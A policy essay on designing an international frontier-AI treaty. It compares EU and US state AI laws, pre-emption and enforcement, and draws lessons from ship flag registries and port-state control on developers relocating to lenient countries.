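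A platform should also have to take weights down when the national authority orders it. This would stop casual downloads, although people could still share copies directly or find them on a platform in a country outside the treaty.

The law could require more of companies that run an open model for paying customers. These hosts can see unusual patterns of use, close accounts and stop offering the model within hours. Few customers own enough chips to run K3.1 Pro themselves, so requiring hosts to watch for serious misuse would cover a large share of its users. A criminal group could avoid these hosts by renting chips and loading its own copy of the model, so cloud providers would have to check the identity of customers who run large models as well as those who train them.

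## The EU AI Act and American state laws: how uniform must national rules be?

Moonshot probably has legal duties for Kimi K3.1 Pro in the EU and none in California, where the compute threshold is ten times higher. Negotiators of a frontier AI treaty would have to decide how many such differences to allow. The EU wrote one regulation for general-purpose models, which applies in all 27 member states without having to be written into national law. California passed its own statute, and New York and Illinois later passed statutes that copied much of it.

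### One regulation and three similar statutes

The AI Act largely bars member states from adding their own restrictions on AI, so it is close to maximum harmonization. The European Union's *Article 88* (2024) also centralizes enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models by giving the Commission "exclusive powers" over them. A national authority that suspects a developer of breaking these rules can ask the Commission to act, but can't fine the developer under them.

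A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the first version of New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. That version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computation to train, as well as cheaper models distilled from them. It also forbade large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The legislature then replaced that text. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now match California's almost word for word, and the ban on releasing such models is gone. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definitions.

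New York and Illinois copied weaknesses in California's law. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists a late amendment that limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". All three states' laws therefore leave out thefts of model weights that harm nobody. New York and Illinois also both set a daily fine for operating a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement. Neither state defines "large frontier model", which looks like a drafting error.

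Lawyers disagree about the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common regulatory model, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Both are partly right, because the laws share definitions but differ in their deadlines, offices and audit rules. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, so few large developers could realistically avoid them.

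### What nine frameworks share

CSIS compared nine frameworks in an analysis that covers the period up to June 2026. Six are American state bills: the three that became law, the vetoed SB 1047, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers are expected to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them.

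They differ much more on whom and what the rules cover.

| Question | Answers in the frameworks |
|---|---|
| Who has duties? | Developers in all of them; also outside evaluators in Illinois and Michigan; cluster operators and auditors in SB 1047 |
| How big must the developer be? | Over $500 million in revenue for full duties in California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts; over $100 million spent on computation in a year in Michigan; no minimum in the EU |
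| Which risks? | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes in every state bill; loss of control in most; threats to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation only in the EU |
| How much harm counts as catastrophic? | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the three state laws, 100 in Michigan, or $1 billion in damage; no such figures in the EU |
| Is an outside audit mandatory? | Yes in Illinois and Michigan; California, New York and Massachusetts ask only whether outsiders were involved; the EU Code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions |

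The choice of compute threshold greatly affects how many models a law covers. According to CSIS, Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 in May 2026. The EU's threshold of 10^25 therefore covered about six times as many models as a threshold of 10^26 would. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers seldom publish their training compute.

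CSIS attributes the similarities between the EU and American state rules to the people and companies involved in both, rather than to the EU exporting its rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 in California and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the report that shaped SB 53. The same few developers lobbied in every jurisdiction, and President Biden's 2023 order had already set a threshold for all of them to start from. Once California had passed a mild law, the bills in New York and Massachusetts became more like it.

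That history explains why CSIS warns that the most widely accepted measures are a "minimum common denominator". New York dropped its ban on risky releases, and no state kept SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model publicly because of what the model could do to other people's software. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled that decision. A treaty limited to what existing laws share would produce many published documents but would not let governments stop a release.

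Illinois is a partial exception. It passed a requirement for outside audits nine months after SB 53 became law, even though California and New York had both removed that requirement from their bills under industry pressure.

### A developer with $400 million in revenue

Suppose a company with $400 million in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and offers it in the EU and all three states. The table lists its duties once each law is fully in effect.

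| Duty | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model and reduce its risks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Publish a safety framework | No, but the Code expects a summary where needed | No | No | No |
| Publish basic facts about the model | A summary of its training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report the most serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report | Yes | Risk staff | Not in this law | Risk staff |
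| Hire an outside auditor | No, but the Code expects outside evaluation | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the reporting rules | €15 million | None in this law | None in this law | None in this law |

Article 51 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) sets a threshold with no revenue test, so this developer has the same duties as Google. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model adversarially, for example by trying to make it help with an attack. Three per cent of the developer's turnover would be $12 million, so its maximum fine is the fixed amount of €15 million. If the model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, the developer has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

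The states require much less. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) gives smaller developers a few duties, although CSIS describes it as covering only developers above $500 million. Smaller developers must publish a short report with each new model, listing such things as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The penalty clauses in California, New York and Illinois name only large developers, but California's Attorney General might still sue a smaller one under general unfair competition law.

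Revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is, and a laboratory with billions from investors but no product would count as small. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer whose sales passed $500 million in February 2027 would remain small until January 2028. It does include affiliates, so Google couldn't qualify as small by training models in a subsidiary with no sales.

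Other tests also have gaps. Michigan's spending test would cover the laboratory without a product, but as chip prices fall, developers could use more computation each year without reaching the threshold. New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at its accredited colleges. The simplest approach for a treaty would be to assign safety duties based on the amount of computation, with a power to designate dangerous smaller models, and to use revenue only to set fees and fines.

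### The case for a floor and the case for a fixed rule

EU consumer law shows how much the choice between minimum and full harmonization matters. Belgium used to ban most combined offers, such as free breakdown cover with a tank of petrol. In 2009 the EU's highest court held that Belgium couldn't keep that ban, because the directive on unfair commercial practices had fixed a common level of protection that member states could not exceed. Under minimum harmonization, Belgium could have kept its stricter rule.

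Supporters of a floor would say that AI regulation is too new for anyone to fix the right level. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat California's law as an experiment that can give the federal government evidence. Illinois will add to that evidence from 2028, when its annual audits start. If outside auditors find problems that developers had missed, other states can copy the audit requirement, and if they find nothing, Illinois can drop it. A uniform rule set at California's level would have prevented Illinois from testing audits.

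A floor also lets one legislature respond to a new danger while others are still debating it. And it's easier to negotiate, since cautious governments can sign without weakening their existing laws.

The first argument for a fixed rule is that differences between laws leave gaps. The developer above must test its model for systemic risks if it sells in Paris, but not if it sells only in Chicago. Differences also raise compliance costs. After one incident, a large developer may have to notify an emergency office in California, the financial services department in New York, and two offices in Illinois, and not all by the same deadline. (CSIS gives Illinois a typical deadline of 15 days, but the final text sets 72 hours.) Four notices are a small burden for a company with billions in revenue, but a different form for each of sixty countries would be a more serious one, especially in the first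 days after an incident.

The best argument for uniformity is mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's findings instead of repeating the work. All three state laws let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state has approved that rule. None accepts a report filed in another state. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires comparable outside audits. Each extra duty in a strict state can therefore give that state a reason to refuse another government's work, which would weaken the system of mutual assurances that Caputo and colleagues want.

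### The American fight over pre-emption

A federal law can set a minimum standard for the states or forbid them to go further. Forbidding them is called pre-emption, and combined with a federal rule on the same subject, it amounts to maximum harmonization.

The first attempt to pre-empt state AI laws would have removed the states' protections without putting common ones in their place. It was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Congress considered and dropped in 2025. That December, President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override the states' existing and future AI laws.

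A bipartisan House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, comes closer to harmonization. It would override state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The override would apply to laws on AI development (GovTech, 2026, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*). CSIS finds that the draft's federal duties for frontier developers follow the same pattern as the state laws.

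The draft's supporters can argue that one state shouldn't set terms for the others, because developers sell the same model nationwide. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. States couldn't add the missing protections during those three years, even if a new kind of incident exposed a gap in the federal rules.

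The state laws stand until Congress acts. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has opposed every federal move towards pre-emption since December 2025. EPIC is clearly right that a president can't erase these laws, since an executive order can't repeal a state statute. An agency can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democrats' midterm victory to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could lead to a federal standard.

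States also override local rules. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted after 2024 on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

An American law implementing a treaty should therefore specify whether states may impose stricter rules. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors had charged a woman under the chemical weapons statute for spreading toxic chemicals on her rival's car door, mailbox and door knob. The Supreme Court read the statute narrowly because Congress hadn't clearly said that it covered such local crimes. A court could read a vague AI statute just as narrowly if a state and the federal government both claimed jurisdiction over a case.

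### One text, enforced unevenly

The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, has applied in the same words in every member state since May 2018. When a case crosses borders, the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment takes the lead. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that country is Ireland. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated that 98 per cent of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved, a figure the Irish regulator disputed.

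The lead authority has to show its draft decision to the other authorities, so some disagreements about penalties are on record. If the others object and they can't reach agreement with the lead authority, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute, and its decision binds the lead authority.

| Case | Fine Ireland first proposed | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information for users (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
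| Facebook, legal basis for advertising (January 2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the United States (May 2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

In the first two cases, regulators who applied the same articles to the same facts reached a fine four to eight times what Ireland had proposed. The companies bring Ireland jobs and tax revenue, which may have encouraged leniency, but there is no proof that this influenced any decision. Ireland also handles an unusually large number of cases, against companies that appeal almost everything, and it has imposed more in total fines than any other member state. In 2025 the EU adopted deadlines for cross-border cases, generally 12 to 15 months, with extensions for complex ones.

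Central enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models avoids relying on one country's regulator, as EU data protection law relies on Ireland's for many large technology companies. National authorities still enforce the rules for many other AI systems, and EU legislators warned of "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement" in a Council of the European Union text of the law that amended the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is now in force.

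The drawback is that enforcement depends on one office. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects to keep its formal powers for when cooperation fails. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their practices. He also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computation and test results. If the Commission was lenient with an American developer to avoid a trade dispute, no national authority could fine that developer under the same rules, whereas in the United States three attorneys general can each bring a case.

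The GDPR lets a national regulator take urgent measures without waiting for the lead authority, but only on its own territory and for at most three months. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it isn't in the EU, used this power in 2023. That July its regulator temporarily banned Meta from targeting advertisements at people in Norway based on their behaviour, and from August it fined the company a million kroner (about $100,000) a day. In October the European board had Ireland extend the ban across the whole area that applies the GDPR.

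### What to fix and what to leave open

A treaty could set a floor for some parts of the national statute and a fixed rule for others. The division below is an inference from the European and American experience, and no AI treaty uses it.

| Part of the national law | Treaty rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, counting method and report forms | Identical everywhere | Every state counts fine-tuning towards the total and uses the same incident form |
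| Duties and penalties | A minimum that states may exceed | One state adds yearly audits; another doubles the maximum fine |
| Institutions | National choice, if they pass the treaty's tests of powers and independence | A new AI agency in one state, a division of the nuclear regulator in another |

States that use identical definitions can still set stricter thresholds, as long as they all count computation in the same way and report it on the same form. The treaty body could then combine their figures.

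Stricter states would also have to accept reports filed in other states on the duties they have in common. If South Korea required an audit that France didn't, a developer that had reported an incident in France would send the same report to the Korean authority, which could ask for the audit but not for a new incident report. Without this rule, each requirement a state added to the treaty's minimum would cost companies more than necessary, and they would lobby harder against it.

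The developer with $400 million in revenue would have to test its model and report incidents in every member state. A government could charge it a lower fee or help with the paperwork, but couldn't exempt it from the penalty clause.

The state where a developer has its headquarters could lead enforcement. If that state took no action within 14 days of a well-founded complaint, any state where the model was available could restrict it on its own territory for three months, as Norway did with Meta's advertising. The treaty body would then decide whether the restriction should continue. The United States and China might refuse to be bound by its decisions, but a published opinion would at least show other governments which regulator had failed to act. A government could use the three months to keep out a foreign competitor, so it should have to publish its evidence and lift the restriction if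 the treaty body disagreed.

### Changing the annexes

Definitions copied from one law to another can soon diverge. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of terms such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can change them. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations while New York and Illinois kept theirs at 10^26, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would meet the definition in those two states but not in California. The EU can change its threshold faster because the Commission can do so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months.

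Treaties have similar shortcuts, since a full amendment that each state must ratify can take years. They usually put technical details in an annex with its own procedure:

- **No objection.** Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change that the Executive Council recommends passes if no party objects within 90 days, and takes effect 180 days after the parties learn that it has passed. A single objection sends it to a vote of all the parties.
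- **Blocking minority.** Amendments to most of the technical rules in the main treaty on ship safety take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage. A party that objects isn't bound.
- **Binding vote.** Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote can speed up cuts in chemicals already on the list, and binds even the states that voted against. The majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. Adding a new chemical still needs ratification.

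The Montreal method fits AI best. Definitions wouldn't stay identical if states could opt out of changes, and a single objection shouldn't delay lowering a threshold that better algorithms have made too high. The parties could change thresholds, counting methods and forms by a vote that required a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of the rest. A new duty, such as a licence where the treaty had required only a report, would still need ratification. The United States and China would probably each want a veto, which would slow changes but might be necessary to get them to join.

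National law must then incorporate the change. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an American appeals court held that a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties, on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, was not enforceable in American courts. An AI statute should therefore require the national authority to adopt a new annex by regulation within, say, 60 days. Otherwise the new figure could remain out of national law for years, as the Novichok listing has in about half the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

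The regulation would also have to deal with training runs already under way. If the threshold fell from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP while a developer was halfway through a run of 8 × 10^25, the developer could have 30 days to report the run and shouldn't be penalized for starting it without notice.

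## Ship registration: how companies pick lenient countries and how other states respond

Even uniform treaty rules bind only the states that accept them, so a developer could move to a country that stays out. Shipowners have had this option for about a century. A ship is subject to the law of the state where its owner registers it, known as the flag state, and on the high seas usually only that state has jurisdiction over it. An owner in Athens can therefore get Liberian tax and labour rules by registering a ship in Liberia. Registries that accept foreign owners are known in the industry as open registries and among critics as flags of convenience. They attract owners with low taxes, simple procedures and freedom to hire cheaper crews.

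### A weak link between ship and state

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define the term. In *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping*, Heidar (2026) explains how the international tribunal he heads has interpreted it. In a case decided in 1999, Guinea argued that it need not recognise the *Saiga*'s registration in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines because the ship had no real connection with that country. The tribunal disagreed, and took the same view in 2014. Under these rulings, a flag state must control its ships effectively, but other states can't disregard a registration just because they think the link is missing. Heidar adds that the tribunal hasn't decided whether a missing link could have other consequences.

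At the start of 2026, Liberia had 447 million deadweight tonnes of shipping on its register (about 18 per cent of the world's carrying capacity), Panama 350 million (about 14 per cent) and the Marshall Islands 318 million (about 13 per cent), according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Greek companies own the largest fleet, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

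Open registries differ greatly in safety. The rates in the table are calculated from totals in the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which cover inspections in European and North Atlantic ports from 2023 to 2025.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
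| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Malta and the Marshall Islands did better than the regional average of about 4 per cent. The shipowners' association ICS also rates the five largest open registries well, giving each at most one negative mark out of 19 (MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026)). ICS's members use these registries, but the port data broadly support the rating.

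Panama removed substandard ships from its register and returned to the Paris MoU's white list in July 2026, after several years on the grey list (The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU “White List”*). It had also set age limits after finding that ships over 15 years old accounted for more than 70 per cent of its detentions, and its fleet shrank by only 1.9 per cent, according to Lloyd's List. This suggests that a large registry can raise its standards without losing most of its customers.

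Some ships that reputable registries reject join a less reputable one or sail under a false flag. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised the problem of false flags at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, in 2017, when about 73 vessels were using its flag fraudulently (IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*). The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026) reports that the IMO counted 529 ships under false flags in the year to April 2026, and that nearly 40 countries had had their flags misused. Many of these ships are tankers carrying sanctioned oil. Naftemporiki's *False flags and fraudulent registries on the rise* reports that the analytics company Windward identified 18 fraudulent registries.

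In June 2026 the IMO issued its voluntary *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026). Under the guidelines, a registry should see proof that a ship's previous registry has removed it before granting the ship permanent registration, and should let anyone check a certificate online. Registries should also report ships they remove for breaking the rules, so that owners can't simply register them under another flag.

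### What ports do about it

A ship in a foreign port is on that state's territory, so its flag protects it much less. In 1982, European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). Nine such regional agreements now cover most of the world. Inspectors choose ships partly by their flag's record, check certificates and equipment, and detain a dangerous ship until it is fit to sail. The region's ports can ban ships that repeatedly fail inspection.

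The main shipping treaties also require port states to give ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment". If a flag state stays out of the pollution treaty MARPOL, its ships must still meet MARPOL's requirements when they call at a party's port. An owner therefore gains little by registering a ship in a non-party state if it sails between treaty states.

In 2025, Paris MoU inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections and detained ships 688 times (IIMS, *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*). The detention rate rose from 4.03 to 4.18 per cent, and the number of bans reached 19 (Paris MoU, 2026). Inspectors in Asia-Pacific ports carried out 35,546 inspections and detained ships 1,255 times, a rate of 3.53 per cent (Tokyo MOU, *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*), down from 3.67 per cent in 2015. In the Black Sea, the detention rate reached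 6.78 per cent, the highest since 2007 (IIMS, *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*).

These rates don't show whether inspections make ships safer, because inspectors deliberately pick risky ships and may get better at finding them. Pierre Cariou and colleagues (2008) tracked the same ships through Swedish records and found that the number of deficiencies fell by about 63 per cent between a first inspection and the next. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, since a ship inspected at its worst is likely to look better next time. The Tokyo MOU points to falling casualties and their strong correlation with its detention rate (World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*). But it is judging its own work, and newer ships and better navigation equipment could also explain the decline.

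Regions also rate the same flag differently. Vanuatu is on the Paris MOU's black list but in the middle group of the Tokyo MOU's *Flag Performance List*. Inspectors in strict ports can't check a tanker that avoids those ports and transfers its oil to another ship at sea.

### What an AI developer can move

Unlike a ship, which has one flag state, an AI developer can fall under the jurisdiction of several governments, because its registration, staff, chips and customers can each be in a different country. Every data centre is also on some state's territory, so at least one government can always stop a training run, whereas a ship's flag state may be the only one that can stop it on the high seas.

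| What | How easily it moves | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Weeks or months | Taxes, investors, and laws that also look at headquarters or control |
| Staff | Months, or no move if they work remotely | Visas, families and rival employers nearby |
| Training site | Days if the developer rents existing chips | Few clusters are large enough for a frontier run |
| Release site | Hours | Rules in the countries where the users are |
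| Chips | Slowly | Export licences and a few suppliers |
| Power | Hardly at all | 100,000 H100s need roughly 140 megawatts, and a new grid connection can take years |
| Large markets | Not at all | Customers stay where they are |
| Security clearances | Not at all | Defence customers require cleared staff and approved sites |

A rational developer would compare what a gap in the law saves with what it costs to use. On that basis, the gaps rank roughly as follows, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement:

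1. **Permission to train.** If one country requires a licence and another doesn't, the developer could save months, or rescue a project that its home country would forbid. It can rent chips abroad and keep its staff at home.
2. **Publication of weights.** A subsidiary in a country without release rules can make a model available worldwide in an afternoon.
3. **Internal use.** Where duties begin only when a model goes on sale, a developer can use it for its own research without moving anything.
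4. **Company nationality.** A new registration abroad helps mainly in combination with training abroad, because the old home state may still have jurisdiction over the staff and offices.
5. **Reports, audits and small fines.** Moving a headquarters to avoid a 15-day incident report or a $1 million penalty would cost far more than it saved.

A split training run is a version of the first gap, so negotiators should worry more about countries without training or release rules than about small differences in reporting deadlines.

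### Have developers moved?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that companies move training abroad more readily than their headquarters. The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, and they planned to bring the finished model home. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were also training models in South-East Asia. These companies wanted chips that American export controls kept out of China, not lenient safety law. But they showed that a developer can train abroad without moving its headquarters, and a company facing a strict licence at home could do the same.

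Smaller companies can move their headquarters too, but the government of the country they left may still claim some authority over them. Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules.

Large developers have been slower to leave. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California while state officials examined the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no such plans, and it stayed. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June 2026, the company complied within hours. Neither case fully tests whether large developers would move to avoid regulation, because California's safety law costs little to obey and Anthropic could not easily have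 escaped a federal export order by moving.

Developers can also withhold a model from a strict market. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gave no rights to companies or individuals based in the EU. Withholding a model is cheaper than relocating and leaves regulators with nothing to inspect, but it also deprives EU users of the model.

If shipping is a guide, companies will move for modest savings once moving is cheap. In 2025, owners changed flags at a record rate, and some moved from Hong Kong's flag to Singapore's to avoid new American port fees, according to World Ports. Frontier AI is harder to move for now because it depends on scarce chips and power. If large computing clusters become common in many countries, renting one abroad could become almost as routine as changing a ship's flag.

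### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a response that resembles port control. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify states, rather than companies or models. It would check whether a state had written the standards into its law and could enforce them, much as the FATF rates both laws and results.

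To earn a certificate, a state might need three kinds of licence:

- for developing and releasing models above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP
- for companies that train with more than a set amount of computation
- for data centres above a size such as 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies or projects

Certified states would then ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and ban exports of advanced chips to those states. Aviation already works partly this way. The UN's aviation agency audits each country's safety oversight, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if it finds that the oversight falls short of the agency's standards.

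The organization could also make these trade rules a condition of certification. Governments usually hope that others will bear the cost of punishing a violator, but a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would now risk its own certificate, so enforcement would become the default. However, if one important market left, others could follow. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found treaties with trade provisions much more likely than others to achieve their aims.

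If a developer in an uncertified country sells a chatbot to a French bank, the French authority can order the bank to stop using it. But if a South Korean carmaker used the same model to design its brakes, the import rule, read literally, would also bar its cars from France, and customs officers could not detect the model's use by inspecting a car. A workable statute would cover AI services and products that contain a model, but not goods merely designed with one.

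**Trade law.** World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let states restrict trade to protect life or essential security if they don't discriminate arbitrarily. A restriction may have to pass a necessity test, which weighs how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would work. Trager and colleagues think their rules would probably pass because they would follow an international standard. The narrower import rule would have a better chance than the broad one because it is milder. A ban that exempted an uncertified ally would be hard to defend. Governments can't rely on the security exception alone, since a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that panels may review such claims. However, the WTO has lacked the judges to hear appeals since December of that year, so a dispute might never reach a final ruling.

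The plan works best against a small country that hosts foreign developers, because that country needs chips and customers from elsewhere. Like Belfield's condition on chip imports, it would put less pressure on the United States and China if they refused to cooperate. Banning American models would hurt banks and hospitals in the other member countries and invite retaliation. A chip ban on China would give Chinese chipmakers more customers.

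Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation. They suggest reserving board seats for the states most advanced in AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, or starting with a smaller club. A club without the United States could bargain with access to its members' markets but would have little control over chips.

The proposal also excludes AI that a state builds directly for its military or intelligence services. A government could exploit this by putting a developer's training run under its defence ministry.

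A chip export ban doesn't stop a developer in an uncertified country from renting chips in a certified one. The data-centre licence prevents this if operators check who their customers are and who controls them. Stopping imports of uncertified AI is harder. A certified state can forbid its companies to pay for an uncertified online service, but individuals can reach it through a foreign connection, and downloaded weights don't pass through customs.

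Some states are too poor to build a regulator, so the organization would offer to monitor companies for any state that asked, while the state imposed the penalties. It could also send experts, as the aviation agency did after a 2016 audit found problems in Kyrgyzstan. In shipping, hiring a contractor has worked for the Marshall Islands, where a private firm runs a well-rated registry. But Gabon and the Comoros both hired a company in the United Arab Emirates that later came under Western sanctions. A firm that earns a fee for each ship has a reason to accept bad ones, so an AI inspector's income should not depend on how many developers a country attracts.

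A country with no frontier developer and no large cluster should be able to get a simpler certificate. It would still need a ban on unlicensed training runs, a register of large data centres and an official who answers questions. Without this option, a ministry in Malawi could lose access to chips for crop forecasting because it had no experts in testing frontier models.

### Market access or chip supply?

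Governments could also set conditions on market access or chip access without a certification body. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to meet certain obligations for access to the EU market. American export controls set conditions on chip exports, although their main purpose is national security rather than common safety rules.

| | Market access | Chip supply |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Before or during sale | Before training |
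| Whom it reaches | Developers that want customers in treaty states | Developers that need new chips, or rent them from a licensed operator |
| Whom it misses | Developers that use models internally or publish weights from abroad | Owners of existing, smuggled or home-made chips |
| Who can use it | Any large market | Mainly the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands |

Restricting market access is the more effective way to put pressure on an established company. A developer with $40 billion in annual turnover, a quarter of it in treaty states, would lose $10 billion a year by leaving those markets, while a laboratory with investors but no customers would lose no revenue.

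Restricting chip supply would also constrain that laboratory, but slowly. If frontier training computation keeps doubling every six months, a developer that can't expand its cluster would have a quarter of the frontier's computation after a year and a sixteenth after two. Even then, better algorithms might let it train a dangerous model on the chips it already had. Export controls therefore need to start before a country has large clusters, and sale contracts should let the supplier withhold spare parts and software updates if the country later loses its certificate.

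The best equivalent of a port inspection is to require compute operators in treaty states to check, before renting out a large cluster, that the customer has a licence that meets the treaty's minimum, wherever the customer is based. The issuing authority should publish its licences online so that operators can spot forgeries. A developer that moves to another country should have to show the new authority a statement from the old one listing any open investigations or unpaid fines, much as a shipowner must show that the last registry has released the ship.
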